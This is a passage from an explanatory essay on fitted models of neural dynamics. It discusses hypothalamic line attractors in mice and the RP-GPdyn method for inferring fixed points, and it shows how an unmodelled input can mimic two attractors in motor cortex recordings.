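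Oxytocin and vasopressin are slow-acting chemical messengers that could play this role. In *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*, Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues used gene editing in adult mice to disrupt these neurons' receptors for both messengers. The mice attacked less, their neural activity was less persistent, and the line attractor disappeared from the fitted models. The neurons' overall activity and their responses to particular sexes and behaviours fell only slightly, so the editing had not simply silenced them.

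This shows that the persistence depends on receptors in the neurons themselves, but not that the neurons produce the messengers, which can also come from elsewhere in the hypothalamus. Fewer attacks would also change the input these neurons receive during an encounter, which could shorten the fitted time constants. The stimulation experiment avoids that problem because no other mice were present. I find the two experiments much more convincing together than either alone.

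Neither experiment shows that moving activity along the line makes a mouse more aggressive. Stimulation caused no obvious change in the behaviour of the head-fixed mice, and disrupting the receptors could have reduced attacks through another mechanism. In the group's later review, *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus*, Nair, Vinograd and colleagues (2025) write only that approximate line attractors "may" encode the intensity and duration of such states.

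The line attractor may also change with the animal's physical state. The Transmitter's *Cracking the neural code for emotional states* describes a preprint from the same laboratory in which activity decayed more slowly in hungry mice than in fed ones, and starvation eliminated the line attractor. It also describes a line attractor for sexual arousal in female mice that forms only during certain parts of the reproductive cycle. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (Liu, Nair and colleagues, 2024) first reported that attractor. A single fitted flow therefore describes these neurons only under particular conditions.

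### Inferring two states in frontal cortex

Stimulating the right neurons may be harder in the cortex. Juan Gallego, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the hypothalamus studies, told The Transmitter that individual cortical neurons map less clearly onto the dimensions of a fitted model. The quality of the model therefore matters even more in the cortex.

Rosinski and colleagues studied the anterior lateral motor cortex, which helps a mouse plan movements. In their task, a mouse hears one of two tones, waits two seconds and then licks to the left or right. Activity during the wait predicts the choice. Earlier studies had proposed that this activity settles into one of two attractors. Nair and colleagues note that experimenters had already seen activity in this area return to an attractor after being perturbed.

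Rosinski and colleagues' model, called RP-GPdyn, uses the GP prior with listed fixed points and Jacobians. In place of an observation model, such as a Poisson distribution for spike counts, it learns a function g(z|x), which gives a probability density for the state z after seeing a vector x of spike counts. Bayes' rule then turns this around. If the dataset contains N vectors, the probability of the nth one given the state is

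P(xₙ|z) = g(z|xₙ) / [g(z|x₁) + … + g(z|x_N)].

Suppose there are three recorded vectors, and g assigns the state z densities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model then gives the vectors probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Because it distributes probability only among recorded vectors, it doesn't need to compute how likely a neuron is to fire five times rather than four.

The method still assumes that noise is independent across time, so that recordings at different times are independent once the latent states are known. Bursts of spikes violate this assumption. The method also needs a reference set of recorded vectors for comparison, taken either from all times or only from the same moment in different trials.

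The choice of which vectors to compare can change the flow considerably. Rosinski and colleagues fitted model versions without listed fixed points to recordings from a monkey's motor cortex during reaching movements. Pooling vectors across time gave a rotating flow, while comparing only vectors from the same moment gave paths that looked more like the reaches. Both results came from the same recordings, so they depend partly on this choice and not only on the neurons.

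### A simulated decision circuit

Rosinski and colleagues first checked that the model could recover two attractors and a saddle from a simulated Duffing oscillator. They then tested it on a harder case, a simulated network of 2,000 spiking neurons that classifies a cloud of dots as moving left or right. Two groups of 240 excitatory neurons represent opposite answers and compete through inhibition. The model received the spike counts of all 1,600 excitatory neurons over 2,193 trials, but no information about which neurons belonged to which group.

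The learned two-dimensional flow had two stable points, one for each decision, along with a saddle and an unstable point. Trajectories started close together, then each moved to one of the two decision areas. When the dots gave no information about direction, the model still predicted the circuit's eventual choice well above chance from the early part of a trial.

The list of four fixed points is probably incomplete. Far from the data, the mean of this GP sends every state back towards the origin, so the counting rule from the three-bit network should apply. If the unstable point repels in both directions, the rule requires two saddles to accompany it and the two stable points. The list has only one, so the flow should contain at least one more, perhaps in a region that no trajectory visits.

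The simulation also violates the model's assumption of no external input. The dots were visible for the first second of each analysed trial and absent for the last half second, and their strength and direction varied between trials. A model with a single flow cannot represent these changes directly, but it can partly compensate by using the state's position as a substitute for time, because the state is usually near its starting point early in the trial, while the dots are visible.

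The unstable point may be an example. The circuit had half a second to settle before the dots appeared, but the analysis excluded this period. The training data therefore included activity near the starting point only while a stimulus was driving it away. Without a stimulus, the circuit's resting state could be stable even though the learned flow is unstable there. The evidence for the two decision states is stronger, because the training data also included activity near them after the dots had disappeared.

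### A fixed point that returned with every seed

The real recordings contained far less information. The main example had only 59 neurons and 163 trials. Rosinski and colleagues fitted the model to 80% of the trials and gave it three fixed points, the smallest number that can represent two attractors with a saddle between them. The learned flow supported the idea of two stable states, but one of the three fixed points appeared to be erroneous, and it returned with every random seed.

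To test the model, the team inferred the latent state from the first 0.4 seconds of the waiting period, ran the dynamics forward and predicted which way the mouse would lick. RP-GPdyn did about as well as SING across four recording sessions. This result is useful evidence about prediction but weak evidence that the dynamics have two attractors. If left and right trials are already separate after 0.4 seconds, any flow that keeps them apart will predict the choice, even one that hardly moves the state.

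The agreement between seeds is also weak evidence because all the fits use the same trials. Suppose the true flow at some state is 0.05, and the limited number of trials gives the estimate a standard error of 0.05. The estimate then has a 16% chance of having the wrong sign, which could create a false fixed point. Every fit that matches the data well would then include that point, whatever its seed. The fixed points' starting locations also come from the same small square each time.

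Resampling the trials would test the relevant uncertainty, which is how much the estimated flow varies with the sample of trials. If the estimated flow were −0.01 with the same standard error, about 42% of resampled datasets would give a positive flow, and a fixed point that depended on the sign would often disappear. Comparing recording sessions would be a stronger test. Their latent coordinates would differ, so the comparison would have to use the number of fixed points, their stability and their relation to the choice, rather than their positions.

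Rosinski and colleagues propose starting with too many fixed points and letting training disable the extras, as Duncker and colleagues did. Starting with more than three makes sense because, if one of only three is wrong, the list lacks either one of the two attractors or the saddle between them, although the flexible GP may still contain the missing point elsewhere. The version of RP-GPdyn they tested also has no noise term that could relax a misplaced fixed point, so training can only move it.

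But pruning works least well when data are scarce, which is the situation that prompted the proposal. In the earlier account of pruning, the data determined the flow v at a listed point exactly, and the best τ, the standard deviation that the prior allows there, was |v|. If v is only an estimate with standard error e, it has a total variance of τ² + e², and the value of τ² that makes it most probable is

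v² − e², or zero if this is negative.

If v and e are both 0.05, the best τ is zero, so training would keep the false point and treat it as certain. With four times as many trials, the standard error would halve. If v stayed the same, the best τ would then be 0.043 and the point would start to lose influence. Pruning therefore removes a false fixed point only when the data clearly contradict it. It would not remove one created by an unmodelled input, because the average flow there really would be close to zero.

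### How an input can imitate two attractors

An unmodelled input can create both attractors as well. Suppose a group of neurons has only one resting state, at zero, and receives a constant input u during the waiting period:

x' = −x + u, with u = 1 on right trials and u = −1 on left trials.

The activity starts near zero and moves towards 1 on right trials and −1 on left trials. Positive values of x therefore occur only on right trials, and negative values only on left trials. From these data, a model without inputs learns the flow 1 − x on the positive side and −1 − x on the negative side. This flow has attractors at 1 and −1, each with an eigenvalue of −1, and a border between them at zero, even though the neurons have no memory.

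| Experiment on a right trial | Neurons held by an input | Fitted model with two attractors |
|---|---|---|
| Small push, from 1 to 0.8 | returns to 1 | returns to 1 |
| Large push, from 1 to −0.5 | returns to 1 | moves to −1 |
| Remove the input | falls to 0 | not represented, so activity stays at 1 |

A return after a small push is therefore consistent with both explanations, but a large push distinguishes them if it doesn't also change the source of the input. If the source responds to the neurons it drives, a loop between brain areas may hold the memory, and a model of only one area would represent the whole loop as part of that area.

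Rosinski and colleagues argue that assuming no external input is reasonable in the settings they studied, and cite evidence that the motor cortex runs nearly on its own during movement. The assumption is more plausible for the mice's waiting period, after the tone has ended, than for the simulated decision circuit. But other brain areas may still send signals during the wait, and these may well differ between left and right trials.

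Adding an unknown input to the model does not by itself solve the problem. For any proposed flow f and any smooth trajectory x(t), the model reproduces the trajectory exactly when the input is u(t) = x'(t) − f(x(t)). If the input can take any form, every such flow therefore fits the data equally well. Rosinski and colleagues call the joint problem inherently degenerate for this reason, and leave inputs for future work.

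Researchers can make progress when they know the input or can restrict it. For example, Hu and colleagues added a known input to the gpSLDS when modeling recordings from monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots. The input gave the timing and direction of a 100-millisecond pulse of extra motion, which the experimenters had shown on some trials. The recordings from the mouse hypothalamus include no such record of what the mouse smells.

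Rosinski and colleagues cite another approach, which is to study the differences between trials of the same type. If two right trials have the same input, subtracting one from the other removes that input. In the example above, a difference δ follows δ' = −δ and shrinks from the start of the trial. With two real attractors, small differences near the unstable point would grow before they shrank. The comparison works only if the input is the same on both trials, but a mouse may be more attentive or certain on some trials than on others.
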